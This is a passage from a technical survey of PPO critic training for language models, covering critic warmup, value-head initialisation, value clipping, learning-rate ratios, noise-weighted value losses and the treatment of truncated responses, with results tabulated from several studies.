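"InternLM2 Technical Report", a 2024 paper on a chat model, compares the first two starts, also in RLHF. The critic that started from a reward model had the higher loss for about 20 iterations. After that its loss was consistently lower, and the policy earned higher rewards. The paper suggests that the early loss reflects the difference between scoring a response and predicting its score, and that the later advantage comes from a better representation of the reward model's criteria. InternLM2's training run of about 400 iterations used the reward-model start and included 50 iterations of critic training with the policy frozen.

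Response length and λ could explain why starting the critic from a reward model did lasting harm only in the maths runs. At a token followed by n others, the actual return has a weight of only λⁿ in the critic's target. The average of this weight over a response measures how much information the critic gets from the actual return about its initial error.

| Response length | Average weight of the actual return, λ = 0.95 | Average weight of the actual return, λ = 0.99 |
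|---|---|---|
| 53 tokens | 35% | 78% |
| 500 tokens | 4% | 20% |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.25% | 1.25% |

The summarisation runs in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* used 53-token responses and λ = 0.95, so on average about a third of the critic's target came from the actual reward, and the critic could correct its low scores quickly. The InternLM2 developers used λ = 0.99, which would give the actual reward an average weight of 20% in a 500-token chat response. In their ablations, Yuan and colleagues trained on maths with λ = 0.95 and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At that length, almost the whole target comes from the critic's own predictions, so a critic that starts too low stays too low for a long time.

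This seems a good explanation for why the problem persists, but none of the three groups tested it by varying the critic's starting weights, the length and λ separately. The reward type also changed, from a reward model to a checker. In RLHF, a critic that starts from the reward model has weights already trained on the function it must predict. When the reward comes from a checker, those weights were trained on a different function, so starting from them has less benefit to offset the low early scores.

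Length and λ also don't explain why the InternLM2 developers saw a lasting benefit while Zheng and colleagues didn't. One difference is that the InternLM2 critic started from the reward model's weights without the final layer, so it didn't inherit the low scores directly. It is unclear whether this explains the better result.

In the ablation by Yuan and colleagues, plain PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians. With critic warmup the score was 29.4%, and adding separate λ values for the policy and the critic raised it to 41.9%. The ablation doesn't include a run that keeps the reward-model start but trains the critic on actual returns, which would show whether the critic can unlearn its low scores once real rewards reach every token. The 29.4% run may also differ from plain PPO in more than warmup. Its scores on AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level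 science questions, are identical to those of another run in the paper with λ = 1 for both networks.

### The warmup procedure

Yuan and colleagues describe warmup in three steps: sample and train, monitor, then save the critic. Here is the order with the details that matter in practice.

1. Freeze the policy and sample responses from it, with the prompts, sampling temperature and length limit of the coming run.
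2. Score the responses with the reward that the run will use, on the same scale. In RLHF the KL penalty is zero at this stage if the policy is still identical to the reference model.
3. Train the critic on the actual returns, which means setting λ = 1 for its targets.
4. Sample again and repeat, until value loss and explained variance stop improving on responses that the critic hasn't yet trained on.
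5. Save the critic's weights, load them into the main run and start updating the policy.

Freezing the policy makes the critic's metrics much easier to interpret. While the policy and the prompts stay the same, the return noise and the spread of true values can't change, so the maximum explained variance is fixed. A lasting fall in loss on fresh responses therefore means the critic has improved. Using actual returns as targets also helps, because they don't depend on the critic's own predictions.

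The loss in Yuan and colleagues' warmup fell quickly at first and then more slowly. They interpret the first phase as the critic finding the right range and the second as the critic learning which tokens help. On that reading, the first phase would mostly remove the critic offset, which explained variance doesn't measure. If warmup stops as soon as the loss flattens, the critic may therefore predict the average reward and little else. Explained variance, preferably also computed within each prompt, shows whether the second phase has begun.

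Their stopping rule requires both value loss and explained variance to become "sufficiently low". Including explained variance is presumably a slip, since higher values are better. Zheng and colleagues trained until the loss approached zero, a rule that is also hard to apply literally. Even a perfect critic has a loss equal to the return noise on fresh responses, so a loss near zero suggests that the rewards are either very predictable or memorised.

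Yuan and colleagues also tested the length of the warmup.

| Warmup steps | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.6 | 43.9 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 48.5 | 8.6 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 48.4 | 8.9 |

They chose 100 steps and suggest that further training may overfit. Scores on all three benchmarks improve from 50 to 100 steps. The evidence for overfitting is weaker. At 150 steps the AIME score drops by five points, but the GPQA score barely changes and the Codeforces score rises slightly. The AIME test set also covers only two years of the competition. *Privy to the Foil* (2026), which also trains on verifiable rewards, gives all its critics 50 steps and cites Yuan and colleagues for the practice, while Pan and colleagues used 200 steps on small puzzle games. Step counts don't transfer well between set-ups because the number of responses per step and the difficulty of the prediction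 both differ.

The procedure is different when the critic is a small head attached to the policy's own network, as in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to use tools and rewards correct final answers. Without warmup, the head's first random gradients would damage weights that the policy needs. The warmup also trains the shared network, at a tenth of the head's learning rate, so the policy isn't strictly frozen and developers should check that its responses haven't deteriorated.

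*Bringing Value Models Back* warms up a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a value. The critic first imitates synthetic reasoning traces, then trains on the policy's actual returns. The second stage is necessary because the critic's predictions were still inaccurate after imitation alone. Even GPT-5 predicted these values poorly without knowledge of the policy. The critic has to predict whether this particular policy will finish a line of reasoning correctly, which a strong model may be unable to do even if it knows whether the reasoning is correct.

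### Which responses to train on

A critic that fits the initial policy perfectly can still fit later versions of the policy poorly. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a 35-billion-parameter model trained on maths, science and other tasks with verifiable rewards of 1 and −1. Among responses longer than 24,000 tokens, 5.0% were correct under the initial policy and 61.8% were correct after 1,600 gradient steps.

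With those rewards, the average return on such long responses rises from −0.90 to 0.24. A critic trained only on the first group is likely to learn to associate length with failure, and further training must correct this as the policy gets better at long reasoning. Shen and colleagues therefore trained a "coverage critic" on responses from policies of different strengths, collected in earlier experiments, and compared it with a critic trained only on the initial policy's responses.

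The coverage critic had higher explained variance and lower value loss early in the main run. The gap narrowed as the other critic adapted, and the final policy scores differed by less than one point, 80.78 against 79.86.

The comparison changes the amount of data as well as its source. The coverage critic's warmup included 327,680 responses (7.08 billion tokens), while the other critic's included 65,536 (0.74 billion tokens). The coverage critic trained on almost ten times as much text, and the responses were nearly twice as long on average (about 21,600 tokens against 11,300). A third critic trained on 65,536 responses from the mixed collection would have shown how much of the benefit came from variety.

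In theory, mixed data can also make the critic too optimistic about the initial policy, because a stronger policy succeeds from some prefixes where the initial policy would fail. The early metrics suggest that better coverage outweighed this drawback here. But the method requires stronger policies to sample from, and a team on its first run may not have any. That team can use the initial policy's responses instead, though the critic will probably be less accurate on long responses at first.

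### The new value head

A new value head also makes the first critic updates lopsided. Let h be the network's final hidden state at a token, w the weights of the head, and v = w · h the prediction. For a return R, Shen and colleagues use the loss ½(v − R)². Its gradients are

gradient for the head: (v − R) · h

gradient passed back to the rest of the network: (v − R) · w

A new head has small weights w, while the hidden state h is already large, so the head receives a much larger gradient than the network below it. In the first ten updates of the 35-billion-parameter critic, the head accounted for more than 99% of the squared gradient norm, although it has only 2,048 parameters.

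This can interfere with gradient clipping, which scales down the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a threshold. (Gradient clipping is unrelated to PPO's clipping of probability ratios.) In one set of runs, a norm of 14.5 was typical of the first 20 updates. With a threshold of 1, clipping shrinks every component of such a gradient to about 7% of its size, including those for the rest of the network, even though the head causes the excess.

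Shen and colleagues tested a smaller initial head and a higher threshold as remedies. H is the size of the hidden state, here 2,048, so 1/(H + 1) is about 0.0005.

| Setting | Loss, first 20 updates | Loss, last 20 updates | Updates clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head weights with standard deviation 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 26.3% |
| Head weights with standard deviation 1/(H + 1) | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.3% |
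| Head weights with standard deviation 0.1/(H + 1) | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.8% |
| Head weights all zero | 0.47 | 0.22 | 2.0% |
| Clipping threshold 1 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 99.7% |
| Clipping threshold 10 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 12.5% |
| No clipping | 0.39 | 0.20 | n/a |

The first four rows come from the mixed data and the last three from the initial policy's responses, so losses are comparable only within each group.

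The scale of the head's initial weights clearly affects the loss at the start. With rewards of 1 and −1, always predicting zero gives a loss of 0.5 under this formula. The largest initialisation did worse, averaging 0.72 over its first 20 updates. If the entries of the hidden state are around 1 in size, random weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 make the initial predictions vary by about 0.45. Most of the difference between initialisations had gone by the end of warmup. A small head is thus most useful without warmup, since the critic's first predictions then affect the policy.

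Changing the clipping threshold made no visible difference to the loss, even though a threshold of 1 rescaled almost every update. One possible reason is that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which cancels much of any steady rescaling. Shen and colleagues chose a threshold of 10 because it leaves most updates unchanged and still limits extreme ones. This is sensible, but their results don't show that a threshold of 1 harms the critic.

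They also froze the attention layers and the router during warmup. The router is the part of a mixture-of-experts model that assigns each token to sub-networks. Freezing them limits how far the critic can move from its starting weights.

### Cold and warm starts in a terminal agent

The largest reported difference between starting with and without warmup comes from the *T1* runs. Without warmup, the critic's explained variance started at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of 58 logged steps, while with warmup it never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

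Yang and colleagues warmed up the critic without freezing the policy. They trained both together for one pass over 14,601 tasks, then kept only the critic's weights, discarding the policy and the optimiser's running averages. When the main run began, they gave the critic two rollouts to recalibrate. The critic was still inaccurate early in the warmup, but its errors then affected a policy that they already planned to discard.

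The two runs differ in more than the warmup. The cold-started run used the 14,601 tasks with a reward of 0 or 1. The main run used 15,000 other tasks and rewarded the number of tests passed, which a critic can partly predict from the instructions. Some of the gap in explained variance may therefore come from the tasks and the reward. Measuring the warmup's contribution would require a cold-started run with the main run's tasks and reward.

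Setting all the value head's weights to zero would also have removed part of the deficit, without any warmup. The critic would then have predicted the same number everywhere and started at an explained variance of 0. If half the attempts in the first batch succeeded, the actual starting value of −33.6 means that the untrained critic's predictions had a standard deviation of almost 3, although every return was 0 or 1.

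## Value clipping and what its clip fraction shows

Warmup reduces how far the critic has to move once the policy starts to change, while value clipping limits how far it moves in each round. Value clipping is a modified value loss used in many PPO implementations. Developers adapted it from the policy's clipped objective, often keeping the usual setting of 0.2. That setting means the same thing for probability ratios in every task, but its effect on the critic depends on the scale of the rewards, because the critic's predictions are in the same units.

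### The clipped loss

For one token, let V_old be the critic's prediction before the update, V its current prediction and T the target. The code first computes a held prediction, which stays within ε of the old one:

V_held = V_old + clip(V − V_old, −ε, ε)

The loss for the token is the larger of two squared errors:

max( (V − T)², (V_held − T)² )

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this formula and calls it a stabilisation detail that many implementations omit. The following example uses an old prediction of 0, a target of 1 and ε = 0.2.

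| New prediction | Held prediction | Plain squared error | Squared error of held prediction | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | Towards the target |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Zero |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | 1.69 | 1.44 | 1.69 | Towards the target |
| 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Zero |
| 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.81 | Back towards the target |

When V is 0.3, it has moved more than ε towards the target. The clipped prediction has the larger error, 0.64, which does not change with V, so the gradient is zero. When V is −0.3, it has moved away from the target. The unclipped error is now larger, and its full gradient moves V back towards the target.

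The last two rows show a side effect. The loss is flat from 0.2 to 1.8, which is as far above the target as 0.2 is below it. A critic that overshoots to 1.7 gets no correction from this token until the next rollout batch.

Value clipping can affect a token only if its target lies more than ε from the old prediction. If the target is closer, moving the prediction outside the permitted range always increases the error, and the loss is the plain squared error. When the policy and the critic use the same λ, the gap between the target and the old prediction is the raw advantage, so clipping can affect only tokens whose raw advantage exceeds ε in absolute value.

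### A limit on gradients, not on predictions

At the first gradient step on a batch, V still equals V_old, so clipping does nothing. Value clipping therefore has no effect in a run that takes only one critic step per batch.

At later steps the clip can remove a token's own gradient, but updates for other tokens still move its prediction because all the critic's predictions come from the same weights. Adam's running average also keeps past gradients influencing the updates. A single large step can move a prediction well past the limit before the clip takes effect. PPO's policy clip has the same weakness. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found that the largest probability ratio repeatedly exceeded 1 + ε while PPO trained a simulated humanoid robot.

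Noisy returns make it harder for the prediction to move past the clip limit. Suppose many responses in a batch pass through a state with a true value of 0.7 under a 0/1 checker, and the old prediction there is 0. Once the prediction reaches 0.25, the successful responses fall on the flat part of the loss and contribute no gradient. The failed responses have a target of 0 and still push the prediction down, so it settles at 0.2, well below the true value. If the true value were within 0.2 of the old prediction, the average gradient would move the prediction to the true value.

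Noise is also the best reason to clip. Suppose a state has a true value of 0.5 and the batch contains one response from it, which succeeded. Several passes over the batch will push the prediction towards 1. With clipping, that token stops contributing a gradient once the prediction has risen by ε, which limits how much of a lucky return the critic can memorise. The drawback is that the critic learns more slowly when the prediction needs to move a long way.

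### Matching epsilon to the reward scale

OpenAI's Baselines code, which Engstrom and colleagues treat as the standard PPO implementation, used the same ε for the critic as for the policy. It also divided rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum, which keeps the scale of returns not too far from 1. Developers who copy ε = 0.2 into an RLHF run without similar scaling may be limiting the critic's updates much more tightly.

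For example, reward-model scores might be near 5 while the critic starts at 0 everywhere. If the critic trains on actual returns and moves by about ε = 0.2 per rollout batch, it needs roughly 5 / 0.2 = 25 batches to reach them. A critic initialised from the summarisation reward model in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* would start about 5.5 too low on the response discussed earlier, so it would need about 28 batches. It could take fewer if updates through shared weights push values past the clip range, or more if the learning rate is low.

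With GAE targets at λ = 0.95 and a final score of 5, a critic that predicts 0 everywhere has targets above 0.2 only for the last 63 tokens. Raising ε would therefore help only near the end of the response.

With ε = 0.2 and rewards between 0 and 1, a prediction can cross the entire range in five batches. Clipping should rarely take effect late in training, because true values tend to change slowly by then. In the main *T1* run, which used this ε with program-checked rewards, Yang and colleagues saw the mean reward rise from 0.250 to about 0.345 over the first 50 steps, or about 0.002 per step, a hundredth of ε. The values of individual states can change faster than the mean, but an accurate critic doesn't need jumps of 0.2 to keep up with a policy improving at this rate.

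Their reward, which counts passed tests, also shows how the same ε can affect tasks differently. The median task earns at most 0.2, so once the critic's prediction for it lies between 0 and 0.2, every return is within 0.2 of the prediction and the clip has no effect. The largest tasks can earn about 1.75, so their returns can be far enough from the prediction for the clip to take effect.

Expressing ε as a fraction of the returns' standard deviation makes it easier to reuse a setting across runs. An ε of 0.2 is 40% of a standard deviation for a 0/1 reward at a 50% success rate, but only 12% for the summarisation scores, whose variance was 2.7. Some implementations normalise the value targets, and if they clip the normalised predictions, ε is already measured in standard deviations.

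### Reading the clip fraction

The critic's clip fraction is the share of response tokens for which the clipped prediction has a larger error than the unclipped one. The value loss has zero gradient on these tokens. TRL logs the fraction as `val/clipfrac_avg` and verl as `critic/vf_clipfrac`. The name `clip_frac` alone usually refers to the policy. In the RLHF code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, `clip_frac` counts probability ratios outside the permitted range, and the value loss has no clipping.

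Some code may instead count every prediction that has moved by more than ε, which gives a higher clip fraction. In the example with a true value of 0.7, all the predictions at that state have moved by more than ε, but only the 70% of tokens from successful responses have lost their gradient. Averaging over gradient steps lowers the clip fraction, since the first step on each batch always contributes zero.

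A high clip fraction early in a run is normal if the critic starts far from the returns. If the gap between the mean prediction and the mean actual return shrinks by about ε per batch, clipping is probably limiting how fast the critic learns. In the example with scores near 5, ten batches reduce the critic's offset from 5 to 3 and its contribution to the squared error from 25 to 9, but EV need not change because it ignores offsets.

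If the clip fraction stays high after that gap has closed, the critic's predictions are still changing a lot within each batch. The critic may be tracking real changes in the policy, or it may be fitting noise in one batch and undoing that fit in the next. EV on fresh responses helps to distinguish these cases, because memorising noise shouldn't raise it.

A clip fraction near zero is weaker evidence because it has several possible causes. The critic may be accurate, its learning rate may be too low for its predictions to move by ε, or the run may take only one step per batch. The GAE targets may also be so close to the old predictions that clipping can't act. Whatever the cause, clipping isn't holding the critic back, so raising ε won't improve a poor EV.

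Clipping can also raise the logged value loss above the plain squared error, but never below it, because the code takes the larger of the clipped and unclipped errors for each token. If a prediction moves from 0 to 0.9 and the target is 1, the plain error falls from 1 to 0.01, but the clipped loss with ε = 0.2 stops falling at 0.64. A run with clipping can therefore log a higher loss than a run without it even when their critics are equally accurate. The plain squared error of the predictions made before the update doesn't have this problem.

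### Tests in control tasks

The 2017 PPO paper proposed ordinary squared error for the critic, and value clipping appeared only in the accompanying code. Engstrom and colleagues tested four such additions: value clipping, reward scaling, network initialisation and a declining learning rate. They trained agents on two simulated walking tasks with all 16 combinations, using five random seeds and the best learning rate for each. They report that reward scaling, initialisation and the declining learning rate each had a significant effect on reward, but they give no separate figure for value clipping.

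Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues ran a much larger test on five simulated robots in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). For each robot, they sampled 4,000 configurations, with value clipping either off or at a threshold of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0, and trained three agents per configuration. They compared the clipping settings by the 95th percentile of performance under each, which is roughly what a developer could expect after tuning the other hyperparameters varied in the test. Clipping hurt performance at every threshold, and they recommended leaving it out.

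That result is hard to apply to language models. The default settings in the robot experiments made ten passes over 2,048 time steps in groups of 64, or 320 gradient steps per batch, which gave predictions many chances to reach the limit. One to four steps is common for language models. The robot critics were also small networks that started from random weights, so their predictions had to change more than those of a critic after warmup. With fewer steps and a better start, clipping would probably do less harm, but there would also be fewer large changes for it to prevent.

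Reward scale also complicates the comparison. Andrychowicz and colleagues normalised the value targets by default. They suspected normalisation could interact with value clipping, and switched clipping off when they tested it. They didn't vary the two together, so their results can't show whether the harm from clipping depends on the scale of the predictions.

### Evidence from language models

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test on a language model. It compares PPO with and without clipping on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with RLHF on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and finds no meaningful difference in the reward curves. But the policy clip and the value clip were switched off together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either. A benefit from one could have cancelled harm from the other, though it seems likelier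 that neither mattered much. The paper also reports that clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, but in context this appears to refer to the policy loss rather than the critic's.

Ahmadian and colleagues write that they included the value clip because earlier work had found that it noticeably affects learning in control tasks. They cite Engstrom and colleagues for this, but the significant effects in that study came from the other three additions.

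No published experiment seems to have changed value clipping alone in a language model, either in RLHF or with verifiable rewards. Even so, Zheng and colleagues included it in PPO-max, their recommended RLHF recipe, and two large runs with verifiable rewards used it in 2026.

One of these is *T1*, where value clipping may have had no effect. Yang and colleagues say the policy that generated each batch is one optimiser step behind the policy being trained. If their critic also takes a single step per batch, its predictions still equal the old ones when the code computes the gradient, so clipping never changes the update.

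In *S3AC*, Shen and colleagues make two passes over each batch with the critic, so value clipping could affect their runs. They don't report ε or a clip fraction, and their clipping ablation is about gradient-norm clipping. They train the critic with plain squared error during warmup and switch to the clipped loss when policy training starts. This order makes sense because the critic's predictions need to change most during warmup, when no policy update depends on them yet.

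A proper test would start several pairs of runs from the same warmed-up critic, with clipping on in one run of each pair and off in the other. Each run would need more than one gradient step per batch, and ε would have to be small enough for clipping to take effect, or the two runs would be nearly identical. Comparing unclipped squared error on fresh responses, as well as policy scores, would show whether clipping changes the critic.

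## Learning rate, noisy returns and excluded responses in critic training

Value clipping limits how far the critic moves on each batch, but the learning rate usually matters more. Most developers set the critic's learning rate higher than the policy's, by a factor of 2 to 15 in the runs below. A high rate helps the critic keep up with the changing policy but also makes it fit more of the noise in each batch's returns.

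### Why the critic usually learns faster

Each policy update shifts the true values, so a slow critic keeps predicting the returns of an older policy. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the policy learns from the lagging critic's advantages, and its changes then move the critic's targets again. One remedy, which dates from the 1990s, is two-timescale learning, in which the policy changes slowly enough relative to the critic that it is almost fixed while the critic learns. Shen and colleagues give this as the reason for their critic's higher learning rate.

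The critic can probably also tolerate larger steps because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it solves a supervised regression problem. The next batch can correct a bad critic step, whereas a bad policy step changes the responses that both networks train on next.

A high learning rate makes the critic's predictions noisier. Suppose the true value of a state is near 0.5 and rises by 0.01 per batch, and each batch contains eight responses from that state with returns of 0 or 1. Each batch moves the critic's prediction a fixed fraction k of the way to the average return. The prediction's lag behind the true value then settles at 0.01/k, while noise in the returns adds a variance of k/(2 − k) times 0.25/8 to the prediction.

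| Share of the gap closed per batch | Lag | Standard deviation from noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| 30% | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.011 |

The middle setting does best here. With a slower policy or fewer responses, the best share would be lower.

### Ratios in use

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the critic's learning rate must be about 5 to 10 times the policy's, or training can stagnate or diverge. Its experiments trained agents to shop on a simulated website and to solve Sokoban puzzles. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) used a ratio of only 2 in a study of critic instability.

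| Run | Source of reward | Critic's rate divided by policy's |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 chat model | Reward model (RLHF) | 5 |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated shop and puzzles | 10 |
| Shen and colleagues | Checker | 5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Checker | 15 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Checker | 2 |

The introduction to *T1* gives its ratio as 30, but the section on the critic lists rates of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁶, a ratio of 15. Yang and colleagues did try a ratio of 30 in trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model. Raising the ratio from 10 to 20 there increased EV from −39 to 0.11, and raising it to 30 shortened the warmup further, though reward stayed flat.

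The learning-rate ratio doesn't account for how many steps each network takes. Shen and colleagues make two passes over each batch with the critic and one with the policy. Zhou and colleagues take four critic steps for every policy step. Adam's step size depends mainly on the learning rate, so the critic's weights in Zhou and colleagues' runs could move up to about eight times as far per batch as the policy's, even though the ratio is 2. The extra steps may explain why these runs don't contradict the range that Li and colleagues recommend. Li and colleagues give no scores for the ratios that failed, so it is hard to tell how general their rule is.

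### Fitting the noise of one batch

With λ = 1 and no KL penalty, every token in a response has the same return. A 10,000-token response therefore gives the critic 10,000 targets but only one outcome, and repeated passes can teach it to recognise that response and recall how it ended. (Partly to avoid redundant updates of this kind, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* applies the value loss to only a few states per response.)

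Li and colleagues varied the mix of prompts in each batch while keeping the number of responses fixed. PPO did best with one response to each of many questions, which they attribute to the critic generalising better and overfitting less to individual questions. To get more updates from a batch, they recommend trying smaller mini-batches before adding more passes. Smaller mini-batches give more steps without showing the critic the same returns again.

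### How return noise takes over the critic's gradient

*EasyPPO* analyses this noise in more detail. Zhou and colleagues trained 9-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks with verifiable rewards: algorithmic coding problems with a continuous score, maths problems, and questions that require several rounds of search. They used γ = λ = 1, so the critic's targets were actual returns.

As before, the loss ½(V(s) − G)² gives the value head a gradient of (V(s) − G)h, where h is the network's final hidden state. If e(s) is the critic's error and σ²(s) is the variance of returns from state s, the expected squared size of this gradient, its second moment, is

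E[‖(V(s) − G)h‖²] = ‖h‖² · [ e(s)² + σ²(s) ]

The bracket splits into error and noise, as the value loss does. The average gradient is e(s)h, which doesn't contain the noise, so noise would be harmless with unlimited data. In a batch of a few hundred responses, the noise doesn't cancel completely, and improving the critic can't reduce σ²(s).

For example, one prompt might have returns with a standard deviation of 0.05 and another 0.3. Setting ‖h‖ to 1 gives these squared gradient sizes:

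| Critic's error on both prompts | Consistent prompt | Variable prompt | Ratio of typical gradient sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2525 | 0.34 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0925 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 6 |

Early in training, the critic's error outweighs the noise in the returns, so the two prompts have similar influence. As the critic improves, the prompt with more variable returns comes to have most of the influence, even though the critic has no more to learn from it than from the other. The noise in its returns also disturbs the predictions for other prompts, because all predictions share the same weights.

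Zhou and colleagues checked this on the coding task by computing the critic's gradient for 512 responses at each of steps 30, 60 and 90. Prompts with more variable returns tended to have larger gradients, and the pattern was stronger at the later checkpoints, as the formula predicts.

### Weighting prompts by their noise

Their remedy is to divide each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its returns. The gradient shrinks by the same factor, and its expected squared size becomes

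‖h‖² · [ e(s)²/σ²(s) + 1 ]

so the noise term is equal for every prompt. With an error of 0.05, the two prompts in the example now have squared gradient sizes of 2 and 1.03. Dividing by the variance instead, as is usual in weighted least squares, would leave a noise term of 1/σ²(s), and the most consistent prompts would dominate.

The weight changes which prompts the critic fits first and, if the critic can't fit them all, which ones it fits best. It doesn't change the best prediction at any single state, because multiplying a squared error by a positive constant leaves its minimum in the same place.

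In practice the weights are approximate, because estimating the variance separately at every token would require many extra continuations. Zhou and colleagues instead use one standard deviation per prompt, calculated from its group of 16 or 32 responses. On average this overstates the noise at later tokens, where the earlier tokens have already partly determined the outcome. They rescale the weights to average 1 over the batch. They also set a minimum standard deviation, because a group with identical returns would otherwise get infinite weight. For the maths runs, where rewards are −1 or 1, the minimum is 0.25. As a result, a group in which every response succeeds gets about twice the weight of a group with one failure, and four times the weight of a group with equal numbers of successes and failures.

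The weights also come from the same responses that the critic trains on, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge can introduce bias. For example, on a prompt with a 10% success rate, all 16 responses fail about 19% of the time. Those groups get the highest weight, which lowers the critic's best prediction for that prompt from 10% to about 7%. By symmetry, the best prediction for a prompt with a 90% success rate rises to about 93%. These errors are small but systematic, and larger groups would reduce them.

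The need for groups is a bigger restriction. A run with one response per task, such as *T1*, can't estimate the weights this way, and Li and colleagues found that PPO did best with that kind of batch. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring each prompt's variance in advance and updating it during training, but they haven't tested this.

### Mini-batches and gradient clipping

Weighting doesn't remove every large gradient. A group can look more consistent than it is and get too much weight, and some responses are unusual. Gradient clipping limits the effect of a very large gradient, but it also shrinks the contribution of every other response in the same mini-batch.

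Smaller mini-batches confine this effect to fewer responses. Suppose a batch has B responses in mini-batches of m, and the clipping threshold is c. Replacing one response's gradient with an arbitrary vector affects only one of the B/m clipped gradients, none of which can be longer than c. The average of the clipped gradients therefore changes by at most

2c · m/B

For 512 responses and a threshold of 1, the limit is 2 with a single mini-batch and 0.5 with four. But smaller mini-batches average out less noise, so with four, the variance of each gradient is four times as high. In the proof, the critic's weights are also fixed, whereas the real critic updates them after every mini-batch, and Adam rescales each update.

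Zhou and colleagues tested 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 mini-batches on the coding task, lowering the learning rate as the number of steps rose. EV reached zero sooner with more mini-batches, but it was highest later in training with 4 and 8, and they chose 4. Because the learning rate also changed, it is hard to attribute the difference to clipping alone. Shen and colleagues saw no visible effect on the loss when they changed the clipping threshold during critic warmup.

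### Truncated responses

Some responses reach the length limit before the policy has finished. Their rewards are a poor measure of the quality of the unfinished reasoning, so developers using GRPO often exclude these responses from the update. Developers who do the same in PPO must also decide whether to exclude them from the critic's training.

If the critic trains only on completed responses, it learns to predict the average return of responses that finish instead of the average over all responses. Suppose half the responses to a prompt hit the length limit and earn 0, and 60% of the completed ones are correct and earn 1. The true value at the start is 0.3, but this critic learns to predict 0.6.

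At λ = 1 a wrong baseline normally drops out of the expected policy gradient. That proof requires all possible responses to count, and here the policy update leaves some out. Let C be the event that a response finishes, V_C the average return given C, and b the critic's prediction. Treating the whole response as one action, as Zhou and colleagues do in their derivation, the expected policy gradient over completed responses is

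∇E[G | C] + (V_C − b) · ∇log P(C)

The first term raises the reward among completed responses. The second changes how often responses finish, and it depends on the critic.

If the critic also trains only on completed responses, b approaches V_C and the second term goes to zero. In the example, correct responses get an advantage of 0.4 and wrong ones −0.6. These average to zero over the completed responses, so the updates don't reinforce finishing. The policy could shift to finishing only 20% of its responses, with 80% of those correct. Reward among completed responses would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, while overall reward would fall from 0.3 to 0.16.

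If the critic trains on all responses, the baseline b is 0.3. Correct responses then get an advantage of 0.7 and wrong ones −0.3, averaging 0.3, so the policy learns to finish more often. *EasyPPO* excludes truncated responses from the policy update but keeps them in critic training, so that they still affect the update through the baseline. This update is still biased compared with one that includes every response, but the bias shrinks as truncation becomes rarer.

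Zhou and colleagues compared the options in PPO runs on 200 coding problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens and validation on the FrontierCS benchmark. When they excluded truncated responses from both the policy and critic updates, the share of truncated responses approached 1. Reward among completed responses rose, as the formula allows, but overall reward stayed low. Keeping truncated responses in both updates led to repeated collapses in reward. Excluding them only from the policy update gave the best overall reward, though truncation still spiked near step 160.

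The maths runs support only part of this. Excluding truncated responses from both the policy and critic updates again increased truncation and lowered reward. But excluding them from the policy update alone also eventually led to a collapse, and the best validation score was 60.73, compared with 64.06 for PPO with no exclusions. The evidence against excluding truncated responses from the critic update is therefore stronger than the evidence for excluding them from the policy update.

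### Scores and ablations

The full method combines the policy-only exclusion, the noise weights and four critic mini-batches. Zhou and colleagues compared it with ordinary PPO and several variants, including VAPO, which adds length-adaptive GAE among other changes. All methods had 30 steps of critic warmup. These are the best validation scores from each run:

| Method | FrontierCS (coding) | AIME 2024 (maths) | Search |
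|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, truncated responses excluded from policy update | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO's gains over PPO are 14.89%, 2.28% and 9.47%. The maths gain is 1.46 points, less than half of one problem on a 30-problem test, although each problem's score averages 32 responses. These gains compare each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect the largest difference, which is that EasyPPO remained stable on all three tasks while every other method collapsed on at least one.

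The main comparison has only one run per method and task. On the coding task, Zhou and colleagues also ran EasyPPO and PPO with the policy-only exclusion from three critic initialisations each. None of the EasyPPO runs collapsed, but two of the other three did. If the two methods were equally likely to collapse and two of the six runs did, both collapses would be in the policy-only group 20% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence that EasyPPO is more stable.

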